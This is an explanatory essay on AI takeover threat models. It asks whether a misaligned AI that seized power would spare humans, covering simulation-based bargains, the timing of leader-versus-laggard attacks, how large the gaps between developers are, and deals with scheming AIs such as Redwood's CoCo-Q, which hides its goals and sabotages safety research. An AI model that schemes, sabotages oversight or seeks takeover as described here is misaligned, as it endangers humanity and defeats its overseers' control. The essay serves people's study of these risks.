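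One of Critch's stories shows how little a limited agreement might achieve. Three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each then expands as fast as it can within its own sector, because it wants strong defences in case the others attack later. An organisation that paused for a single day would restart with a sixth as many factories as a rival that had been the same size. The treaty prevents a war, but the organisations keep racing to build, and humans die. An agreement that protected humans would have to limit how fast the AIs built and let them verify each other's compliance.

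The participant who argued that selection would erode concern would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never became able to make such agreements. On this account, the danger to humans depends mostly on how many generations of AIs compete before then, and it is greatest when AIs are strong enough to wreck the planet but can't yet trust each other's promises.

### The case for many AIs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that a world of many AIs has advantages. With a single dominant AI, developers have to get its values right the first time. Millidge points out that people have solved almost no hard problems without trial and error, and he thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had tried without seeing it or its predecessors. If many AIs share power, developers can learn from a bad one and build a better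 one, which may soon overtake it. Developers would also have less reason to cut corners on safety, because those who came second would lose customers rather than control of the future.

He doesn't think one badly misaligned AI would be a catastrophe in such a world. Human societies contain plenty of criminals but remain fairly safe, because most people cooperate and can restrain those who don't. Well-behaved AIs could restrain a dangerous one in the same way, if there were enough of them and attack was not much easier than defence. The comparison would fail if, for example, one AI could release an engineered disease that a thousand others could not stop.

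Millidge is far from certain that many AIs would be safer overall. He has argued that competition could push AIs away from human values, since AIs that spend resources on people may expand more slowly than AIs that don't. Their values might also drift as they learn from each other, and he thinks almost any random change would take them further from what humans want.

Millidge's case and Christiano's mostly concern different stages. The advantages Millidge describes come from good AIs restraining bad ones, which makes a takeover less likely. Christiano asks what happens after misaligned AIs have taken over, when only they can restrain each other. More rivals could therefore make a takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened, especially if the AIs seized power together and then came into conflict over how to divide it.

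## Payment from beyond Earth

If one holder controls everything on Earth, no rival here has anything left to offer it in return for sparing humans. In the inequality G + V + T + C > R, T can then come only from beyond Earth. Trading partners there might be aliens whom the AI meets as it expands, beings who are running our world as a simulation, or civilisations that the AI will never meet, including versions of humanity that kept control of their AI. The holder can't simply seize what these partners offer, as it could with rivals on Earth.

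### Selling humans to aliens

Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, thinks a misaligned AI that has taken over might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it meets aliens who want to buy the scans as it spreads through space. Storing the scans would take almost no resources. If the AI wanted paperclips, kind aliens could pay it in paperclips and then run the scans as living people in a small part of their own territory.

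The AI might have to wait tens of millions of years for a buyer. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Dávid Matolcsi puts the nearest expanding aliens at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would probably have conquered Earth already. To have living humans to sell, the AI would need to keep Earth habitable from the start for a buyer that might not exist. This route therefore favours survival as uploads, which many people would count as death.

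The buyers might not be kind either. Soares expects many bidders with strange purposes, few of them friendly, and he advises expecting "oblivion" after a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt points out that the AI can copy a scan for free, so kind aliens wouldn't need to outbid anyone. But for the same reason, they couldn't stop a worse buyer from getting another copy.

### Rewards inside a simulation

The philosopher Adam Elga described a related puzzle in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in a fortress on the Moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message. Philosophers have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original. Elga concluded that he should surrender, though the conclusion made him uneasy.

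Rolf Nelson applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2007. If humans end up with an AI they control, that AI could simulate AIs that escaped control and treat each one according to how it had treated humans. A real escaped AI would then have to consider that it might be a simulation. The blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) calls this a possible last line of defence, because many things could stop it from working.

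Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name anthropic capture. The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines this as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to do what its simulators would reward. Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for AIs to read. He argues that an AI is probably inside a test of its benevolence, with an unknown number of simulations nested inside each other. An AI that got out of one could not be sure it had reached reality.

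Soares thinks an AI would recognize any simulation humans could build soon as fake. The real world contains far more computing power than humans could put into a simulation, and some things are very hard to fake, such as the response of a global stock market to a superintelligence's trades. He also rejects a plan in which humans ask for half the universe and promise to use it to run simulations that reward the AI with 1% of the universe, because the AI would get 100% by refusing and 51% by agreeing. He doesn't think humans could threaten simulated AIs into obedience either, since an AI that gave in to threats would attract more of them.

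Matolcsi accepts these objections but thinks a better version of the idea avoids them all. In his version, the simulators are far more advanced than we are, ask for very little, and offer rewards instead of threats.

### Matolcsi's proposal

The payers are future humans in a world where people kept control of AI and went on to settle a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wants them to do the following:

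1. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. These only have to fool a young AI, one that can take over a planet but hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they use real planets and watch them with tiny robots.
2. They wait for a misaligned AI to take over inside a simulation.
3. To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes capable of finding out whether it is in a simulation.
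4. If the AI passes, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

Suppose that a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether its world is real or simulated, so it weighs the one planet it would lose by sparing humans in a real world against the ten it would gain by sparing them in a simulation. If it thinks a simulation is more likely, it changes its code so that it can't harm humans, then conquers everything else. As it expands, it becomes more confident that its world is real, because simulators would have little reason to simulate so much space, but the change to its code still binds it.

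Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would still give it two planets if some humans survived in freedom, or if it killed everyone but kept them as uploads. Soares had argued that humans couldn't specify what they wanted from a bargain precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi replies that he mostly wants the AI to leave people alone, and that an AI trained to predict what humans will reward could work that out. He published the plan partly so that a future AI might read it and conclude that civilisations like ours make such offers. Despite the title he gave it, he says the plan involves no trick, because people in luckier worlds would really give up planets to save people in unluckier ones.

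Ten planets wouldn't be enough if sparing humans delayed the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks a year's delay might lose the AI as much as one part in a hundred million if aliens were also expanding towards Earth. He would therefore offer an AI that cared about delay a payment larger than its expected loss, and he thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million of humanity's future resources.

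### When the offer is large enough

Let q be the probability that the AI gives to being in a simulation of this kind. Let r be the reward for passing, and c the loss from sparing humans in the real world, both as shares of the resources it could otherwise have. The AI spares humans if

**qr > (1 − q)c**

This assumes that the AI values every extra unit of resources equally and gets nothing if it fails the test. For illustration, suppose that q is one in ten thousand, r is one in a thousand and c is one in a billion, the upper end of Christiano's guess at what an AI would gain by killing everyone. The left side is then one in ten million and the right side is just under one in a billion, so the AI's expected gain from sparing humans is about a hundred times its expected loss. It would still spare them if it put the chance of being in such a simulation only a little above one in a million.

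The smallest q that works depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Case | Reward | Loss from sparing humans | q must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | One thousandth | One billionth | One in a million |
| Matolcsi's basic offer, with no delay | Ten planets | One planet | 9% |
| A race against a rival that won't pause | One thousandth | One third | 99.7% |

The last row uses the earlier example of two AIs whose industry doubles every month. Payment from far away might therefore persuade a single holder, or a group of AIs that had agreed to stop racing, but it would rarely persuade an AI that was still racing.

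It may seem that the simulators could make q as high as they liked by running more simulations. Suppose that a proportion p of civilisations like ours keep control of their AI. Each of them runs N simulations and divides a share B of its resources equally among the AIs inside them. For every real AI that has taken over, there are then pN/(1 − p) simulated ones. If an AI treats itself as equally likely to be any of these, that figure equals q/(1 − q). Each reward is B/N, so N cancels out of the condition, which becomes

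**pB > (1 − p)c**

Doubling the number of simulations makes an AI twice as likely to be in one but halves what it would get for sparing humans, so its incentive depends on how many civilisations keep control of their AI and how much they are willing to give. If they give one part in ten million of their resources and sparing humans loses the AI one part in a hundred million of its own, then p, the share of civilisations that keep control, has to be above about 9% for sparing humans to be worthwhile. With Ord's figure for the loss from a year's delay, p only has to be above 0.2%.

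Soares also argued that the number of simulations makes no difference. Without simulations, the plan is an acausal trade, in which surviving civilisations pay AIs they predict will spare humans, and AIs spare humans because they predict the payment. Matolcsi agrees that his plan is basically equivalent to this trade. He would still run many simulations, because a young AI might not reason like an ideal maximiser and might take a high chance of being simulated more seriously than a large but unlikely payment.

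Each side also has to predict the other well. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another, and suggests this could make trust easier. An advanced civilisation could simulate a young AI, but the young AI couldn't simulate the civilisation, so it would have to guess whether any civilisation was willing to pay. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal noted that the AI's choices about humans would require the greatest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, when it might still be bad at such predictions.

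### Whether anyone would pay for humans

Soares objects that if others rescued humans, humans would not have made a trade. In a trade, humans would release the AI only if it was going to pay them back. They don't understand its mind well enough to tell whether it would, so a treacherous AI would get out as easily as an honest one and would keep more for itself. If aliens did save humans, he says, humans would have thrown away their part of the universe and then relied on the aliens' compassion.

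He is right about who would deserve the credit, but T in the inequality includes any payment for sparing humans, whoever makes it. Matolcsi also thinks humans contribute a little to their own rescue, because their willingness to pay if they win is evidence that similar civilisations would pay too. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says they would have done the same if they were that big and strong.

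Soares next objects that the payers would have better uses for their resources. If a civilisation wants more people to live good lives, it can support them on its own planets instead of filling some of those planets with paperclips in exchange for lives elsewhere. He also suspects that one large universe full of people is worth more than two half its size. Matolcsi replies that many people don't think about value this way. They would gladly leave a few distant planets unused to stop an AI from killing their friends and children in another world, and they could use their own resources to do so even if everyone else disapproved.

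Several commenters doubted that survivors would still feel this way once they were safe. One compared the plan to a child's promise to spend all their money on comic books and action figures when they grow up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a promise if it covered only one part in a hundred million of their money. After the discussion, he weakened his pledge to say that he would support the scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it unless someone found a serious new objection. If an AI estimated only a 50% chance that survivors would pay, the offer would be worth half as much to it but could still be well worth taking.

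Soares also asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" Simulators could reward an AI for anything, such as making corkscrews or pursuing its own goals well. Matolcsi answers that an AI would consider who had a reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and that the descendants of humans are an obvious possibility. A commenter pointed out that a victorious misaligned AI could also run simulations, and reward AIs that ignored humans. Matolcsi replied that it would have to give those AIs something in return too. People who love Earth might give ten planets to save it, but an AI that only wants paperclips has no reason to give more than one planet to gain one. This seems right for an AI that values all planets equally. An AI with particular plans for Earth or its people might outbid the humans, and Matolcsi accepts that no deal may be possible with some such AIs.

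### Whether civilisations fail together

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality splits into branches in which chance events turn out differently, and Matolcsi hopes that humans in luckier branches would pay for those in ours. Soares thinks there may be almost no luckier branches. AI alignment might be easy enough that nearly all branches succeed, or so hard that nearly all fail. Someone who couldn't tell which was true might give humanity a 50% chance, but if we failed, there would be hardly anyone in other branches to save us. If success depended on 75 quantum coin tosses all going the right way, humans would survive in only one part in 2⁷⁵ of the branches, and everything they had wouldn't buy even one star for the rest.

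Soares later said that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which a star becomes too expensive, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. Greenblatt argues that survival is more sensitive to chance than this figure implies. He points out that small accidents a few decades ago determined whether Soares was born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, those accidents changed humanity's chances by vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agrees that going back 50 years makes a large difference, because different people would be born.

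But a chance of one in ten billion would still be too small. With p that low, even if survivors gave away all their resources, the left side of the condition would be one ten-billionth, less than a loss of one billionth. Greenblatt admits that trade would be difficult with so few surviving branches.

Greenblatt therefore considers a kind of mutual insurance among civilisations on different planets. He imagines three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI. The inhabitants would all give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed, so they agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare the inhabitants. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's risk of destruction falls from 50% to 12.5%. But if the three were certain to share the same fate, the risk would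 stay at 50%.

Soares thinks humanity is like a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Nobody would share an insurance pool with him, so he has to hope for charity. Greenblatt answered that people could join the pool at the age of ten, before any of them had started smoking. Civilisations would similarly gain by agreeing to insure each other before they know how competent they are. Soares thought this sounded like a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print, because competent civilisations would think carefully before joining and would find better ways to insure themselves than a pool full of reckless strangers.

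Greenblatt then limited the pool to civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Even if most of them lose control, he thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% do. If one in a thousand survived and each survivor gave a thousandth of its resources, pB would be one millionth, about a thousand times larger than a loss of one billionth. Soares still thought there was a decent chance that nearly all of them would fail together, because alignment might be too hard for any civilisation like ours. The value of the insurance depends on how closely the fates of different civilisations are linked, and nobody has evidence about that.

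### What Soares conceded

Soares had skimmed the proposal and thought humans were asking for far more than a planet's worth of resources. When Greenblatt corrected him early in the discussion, Soares conceded that the smaller request made the deal worthwhile for an AI that believed it would be paid.

Soares made a larger concession about how a distant civilisation would know which AIs to pay. It would have to guess which AIs had taken over elsewhere, and Soares thought that nearly all its guesses would be AIs that had never existed. A real AI could then be almost certain that it wasn't one of the simulated ones. Matolcsi offered him a bet on this, to be decided by judges, and while they were working out the terms, Soares accepted that his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". The simulators don't need to copy a particular AI exactly, as long as AIs can't tell whether they are real or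 simulated. They could even avoid guessing by watching for real species about to lose control of their AI.

Soares also accepts that the share of aliens who would pay because of an agreement is not vanishingly small. But he thinks the plan amounts to selling humans to nearby aliens. Simulators who secretly give an AI two stars for sacrificing one could instead buy the humans from it for one star and give them the other. He expects most buyers to follow their own whims rather than a contract, so he thinks humanity's future, if it had one, would more likely be strange than pleasant.

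Matolcsi doesn't think his plan is a reliable defence. An AI might dismiss the idea of simulators it has never seen. It might also use weapons of mass destruction during the takeover, because winning matters far more to it than the planets it would lose for killing people. He presents the argument mainly as a reason not to be more than 80% confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone.

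## Will there be one holder or several?

Other AIs can bargain with a holder to spare humans, or draw it into a race that kills humans, only if they are powerful when the holder decides what to do. Whether they are depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, how much its AI speeds up its own research, how quickly rivals copy or steal its methods, and whether an AI can attack faster than its rivals can prepare a defence. A lead of a few weeks might be decisive if AI improves very fast or an attack takes only days, but it might not matter if AI improves slowly and defence is easy.

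### How much of a head start an attacker needs

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put most of these considerations into a model of two power-seeking AIs, a leader and a laggard. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready, while a finished defence stops any attack. Let A be the time an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time it needs to prepare a defence, and L the laggard's delay in becoming able to start on either. Counting from the moment the leader becomes able to start, the leader can strike after A days, and the laggard has a defence after L + D days. The leader therefore wins if

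**A < L + D**

Suppose the laggard is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader strikes on day 6, but the laggard's defence would not be ready until day 63. If the laggard is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use these numbers as averages and vary each slightly at random. The leader is then almost certain to win in the first case but has only a 0.3% chance in the second.

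A laggard that could defend as fast as the leader could attack would still lose, because it would start later. If the leader chose to defend, the laggard could defeat it only if the laggard's lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time (A + L < D). With a 5-day attack and a 10-day lag, the leader's defence would have to take more than 15 days, and a leader that attacked instead would have won on day 5.

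Nobody knows these times, but rough beliefs about which is longest can still give a minimum chance that the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days. This person puts 90% on the lag being the longest of the three and 2% on defence being the longest. The leader wins in both cases, so its chance is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, attack takes longest and either side could win. For example, a leader whose attack takes 30 days still beats a laggard that is 20 days behind and needs 15 days to defend itself.

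Work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1%. But if the defender finds and fixes all 100, the attack fails however hard the attacker looks. More investment could therefore shift the advantage to the defender. Automated tools for finding and fixing flaws would help a laggard most if it had them before the leader was ready to attack.

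An AI that could probably win might still not attack. If it values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 50 and a failed attack at 20, it attacks only if its chance of success is above 37.5%. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker, for example by having other AIs refuse to trade with it.

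Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the leader has to defeat all of them. An AI with a 90% chance of beating each of nineteen rivals has only a 13.5% chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent. It must also divide its resources among the attacks. And an AI that isn't sure it is the leader has more reason to prepare a defence, since a rival it doesn't know about may already be planning to strike.

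The paper notes that its model applies better to computer attacks, which could disable an AI completely, than to war against humans. The model also assumes that the AIs can't bargain with each other.

### Whether gradual progress would keep rivals level

Many people doubt that any developer could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. They expect AI to improve in small steps, with many projects sharing or stealing each other's advances, and they don't think one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument and still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

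He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the last 300 years. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. No country got 30 years ahead, so none conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years.

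A project could open up such a lead without out-innovating the rest of the world. Every project can use public discoveries and its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a company can keep secrets much better than a whole economy. A project with rich investors or government money also wouldn't have to sell its best ideas.

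In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead narrows from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he assumes, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

He later found a more serious mistake, treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks. If each project gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. If it discovers only a tenth of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, its stock of secret ideas grows by at most 100 a year,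 which is far too slow to keep that lead.

Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more powerful, but it also makes the lead shorter. These effects roughly cancel out if most research is public, so a developer would then have to make much of the progress itself to gain a decisive advantage. Even after correcting the argument, he thought that a single company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably do this. He also pointed out that a company wouldn't need to defeat a government in war if it could gain control of one by lobbying and manipulation.

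*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state could gain a decisive military advantage from AI only through an extremely rapid leap. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up. The leading state would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating, because being ahead in AI doesn't protect its cities from missiles. And rivals that saw the leap coming could sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could keep such a large project secret.

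Their argument is a reason to doubt that anyone would gain a lasting lead when governments understand the danger early and can act on it. The argument is much weaker if a company's AI improves quickly inside data centres that already exist for other purposes. They also note that the risk of losing control is greatest, in theory, when AI improves this fast. So if one agent does gain a lasting lead, it is more likely to be an escaped AI than a developer in control of one.

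### The gaps between developers

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. When Epoch AI published the finding at the start of July 2026, the median lead had lasted about seven weeks.

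This counts models rather than developers, and some of the changes came when a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. But Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 in June. The 0.3-point difference is too small to rank the two models, because the plausible range for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 158 to 169. By this measure, at least two companies were level.

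Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up once it is not clearly worse than a closed one. If it has to score higher, the gap grows to six months. They think the true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and leading companies don't always release their best models.

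*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar delay on another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60. The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging seven.

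A laggard can seem to be catching up when its lag is measured in months, even if it is just as far behind in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. An 8-point gap was therefore equal to a year of progress at the earlier pace, but equals only a little over six months at the later one.

### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

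A leader could pull far ahead of its rivals if its AI made research faster and faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs later become its inputs, from a self-sustaining acceleration. Most technologies have feedback loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

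Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs three times as much research. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 18 and the one after that 27, so progress slows down even though AI is helping to improve AI. If each doubling instead makes research three times as fast and the next needs only twice as much, the doublings take 12 months, 8 months and just over 5 months, and keep getting shorter.

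Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. In the same month, Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. Neither finding rules out a smaller effect. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added code that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor, since researchers also need ideas and computing power for experiments.

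### Why a short lead could still be decisive

Several developers can clearly build AI systems of similar strength within months of each other. If progress continues at anything like its recent pace, a developer that reaches some dangerous capability first will probably have rivals close behind. But close behind may not be close enough. Putting the measured gaps into the leader-and-laggard model, with a laggard that needs 3 days to prepare a defence, gives these results:

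| Gap used as the lag | Length | The leader wins if its attack takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Median time that a model keeps the lead | 49 days | 52 days |
| Open models behind closed models | About 120 days | 123 days |
| Chinese models behind American models | About 210 days | 213 days |

The seven-week figure only roughly approximates the lag between rivals, because it includes cases where a company overtook itself. It still shows how short an attack would have to be. An AI might hack into a rival's data centres within seven weeks, but finding every nuclear submarine would probably take longer. A leading AI could therefore have time to eliminate another AI but not to dominate a nuclear power.

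If progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability, even if the rival improves just as fast. If capability doubles every year, a developer seven weeks ahead has an AI about 10% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is three times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 128 times.

Bostrom gave an example of how this could lead to a decisive advantage. Two projects each take a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each project takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. The outcome here depends on whether the lead is longer than the final stage. A seven-week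 lead would be too short, but it would be enough if the final stage took one month.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom's view that the shape of the takeoff affects the outcome. In their model, both AIs take equally long to take off, so the shape makes no difference to how they compare. This follows from their assumption that a finished defence works against any attacker, however capable. They accept that the shape would matter if the stronger AI were more likely to win. A secure nuclear arsenal might hold off an AI 128 times as capable as its owner's, but ordinary computer security probably would not.

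Published scores might also miss the start of a sudden acceleration. A company whose AI had begun to greatly speed up its research would have good reason to keep that AI to itself, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. Public rankings could then show close competition while the leading company had a better model it hadn't released. But chips and power stations take time to build, so an acceleration that needed many more of them could not be very sudden. The recent gaps between developers make a long lead by one of them unlikely while progress is steady, but they give little information about what would happen if it suddenly sped up.

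### Many copies, few parties

The number of AIs that could bargain with or restrain each other depends on how many different goals they have, not on how many developers there are or how many AIs are running. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would probably produce many powerful AIs, partly because competitors would have time to catch up and partly because a commercial developer would license out copies of its system. Competitors' systems might have different goals, but a million licensed copies of one model could all have the same goal. If that goal were to fill the universe with paperclips, the copies would count as one party, because none would need anything in return for helping another or resist a takeover by the rest.

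Copies can still become rivals. If each copy wants resources for itself, the copies will compete even though their code is identical. Owners can also give copies different instructions or train them further on different data. Two copies of the same model that faithfully serve hostile governments are on opposing sides. But if both copies share a hidden goal that they learned before the governments bought them, they may not be rivals even though the governments are.

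Theft can also add a strong competitor without adding a party with different goals. A company that stole the leader's model would catch up at once, but if the model was misaligned, the company would have another copy of the same misaligned AI. Stealing research methods and training a new model with them would be slower but more likely to add a party with different goals. Even then, separately trained AIs may have correlated values, because developers use similar data and methods.

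Copies also share weaknesses. The calculation that gave an attacker a 13.5% chance against nineteen rivals assumed that each would win or lose independently. If all nineteen ran the same model, one flaw might disable them all, and the attacker's chance could be as high as 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see some value in a more varied population of AIs, which would be harder for a single AI to defeat and would have more to gain from trade. But a method that made one of these AIs safe might not work on the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are also unsure whether encouraging more developers would make people safer overall. Having more developers would shorten the lags between them, but would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AIs or to find and disable them in time.

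## Would rival AIs deal with humans or with each other?

When several AIs with different goals share the world with humans, each has to decide whom to help. Humans are best placed to attract help when the leading developer still controls its own AI. A misaligned AI at a weaker company might then do better dealing with that developer than joining a plot that will probably fail.

The rival AI could sell information, such as which other AIs are hiding their goals, how they signal to each other, and where the developer's computers are open to attack. It could do safety research that the developer doesn't trust its own AI to do. It could also agree not to fight, which would spare the developer the damage of a war it expected to win. In return, the developer could offer money, computing power, a promise not to delete the AI, or a share of whatever it controls after winning.

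*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that humans will never offer an AI more than 1% of the future if it can raise their chance of winning by only one percentage point. The limit rises when the AI can help more. Suppose the developer pays only if it wins, and values every unit of resources equally. If help raises its chance of winning from 60% to 75%, it can give away a fifth of its winnings and still expect 0.75 × 80% = 60% of everything, the same as without help.

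| Chance of winning without help | Chance with help | Most the developer would pay from its winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Real people would probably give up more than this, since most would prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to an even chance of all of it. But the last row would stay the same, because a developer with a complete advantage can find hidden AIs itself, do its own research and seize the rival's computers, which leaves the rival with nothing to trade.

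A rival AI should therefore trade its help early. But the developer can hand over a share of the future only after it has won, when it no longer needs the AI's help. The AI has the same reason to doubt humans as humans have to doubt an AI that is growing stronger. The proposal gives the AI some reasons to trust humans anyway. Keeping the promise would be right, it would take only a tiny part of the developer's enormous resources, and many of the people who made the promise might still be alive.

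### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs with poor alternatives to a deal. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue them. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future.

In Redwood's illustration, a company in March 2028 has a model called CoCo-Q that can do all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q would like to take over but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. The company never finds out that CoCo-Q was misaligned. If it had offered CoCo-Q a deal, it might have learned enough to avoid deploying CoCo-R.

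Under such a deal, CoCo-Q would show how it had deceived the company, stop its sabotage, and report security flaws and any secret signals it used with other AIs. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented CoCo-Q's interests. The trustees could sue, which CoCo-Q couldn't do itself because an AI isn't a legal person. Most of the money would stay out of reach until the world was stable and people had better tools for checking whether CoCo-Q had kept its word. CoCo-Q could then spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time to run copies of itself.

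CoCo-Q would do better by betraying humans only if a later AI took over and acted on CoCo-Q's goals. The later AI might happen to share those goals, but Redwood thinks this is unlikely, especially if CoCo-Q mainly cares about itself. Developers could make it less likely by changing the training data between models. CoCo-Q could secretly try to give its successor the right goals, but the company had already failed to give its own AI the goals it wanted, even though it could work openly. CoCo-Q could also hope for a reward, although an AI that doesn't exist yet can't promise one. Redwood compares this to opening the gates of a besieged city in the hope that the attackers will be grateful, which has worked out well for some traitors and badly for others.

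*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* expresses the same choice as an inequality. Let p be the chance that humans win even if the AI works against them, and d the amount by which its help would raise that chance. Let H be the value it places on payment from humans, W the value it places on a takeover by other AIs, and A the value of anything those AIs would pay it. The AI helps humans if

**pH > d(W − H) + (1 − p)A**

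The left side is the payment that a disloyal AI would miss if humans won anyway. On the right is what it gains by tipping the result towards a takeover, plus its expected reward from the other AIs. With invented values of 0.7 for p, 10 for H and 100 for W, the choice depends on how much difference the AI can make and who else is offering to pay:

| Case | d | A | Left side | Right side | The AI helps |
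|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak AI that only humans offer to pay | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 1.8 | Humans |
| A weak AI that other AIs will pay | 0.02 | 20 | 7 | 7.8 | Other AIs |
| The same AI, if it thinks they are only half as likely to pay | 0.02 | 10 | 7 | 4.8 | Humans |
| A powerful AI that only humans offer to pay | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 18 | Other AIs |

Some AIs might be satisfied with a trillion dollars. For them, H equals W and the first term on the right is zero, so even a powerful AI would accept the humans' offer if nobody else paid. An AI that always wants more would demand a large share of the future.

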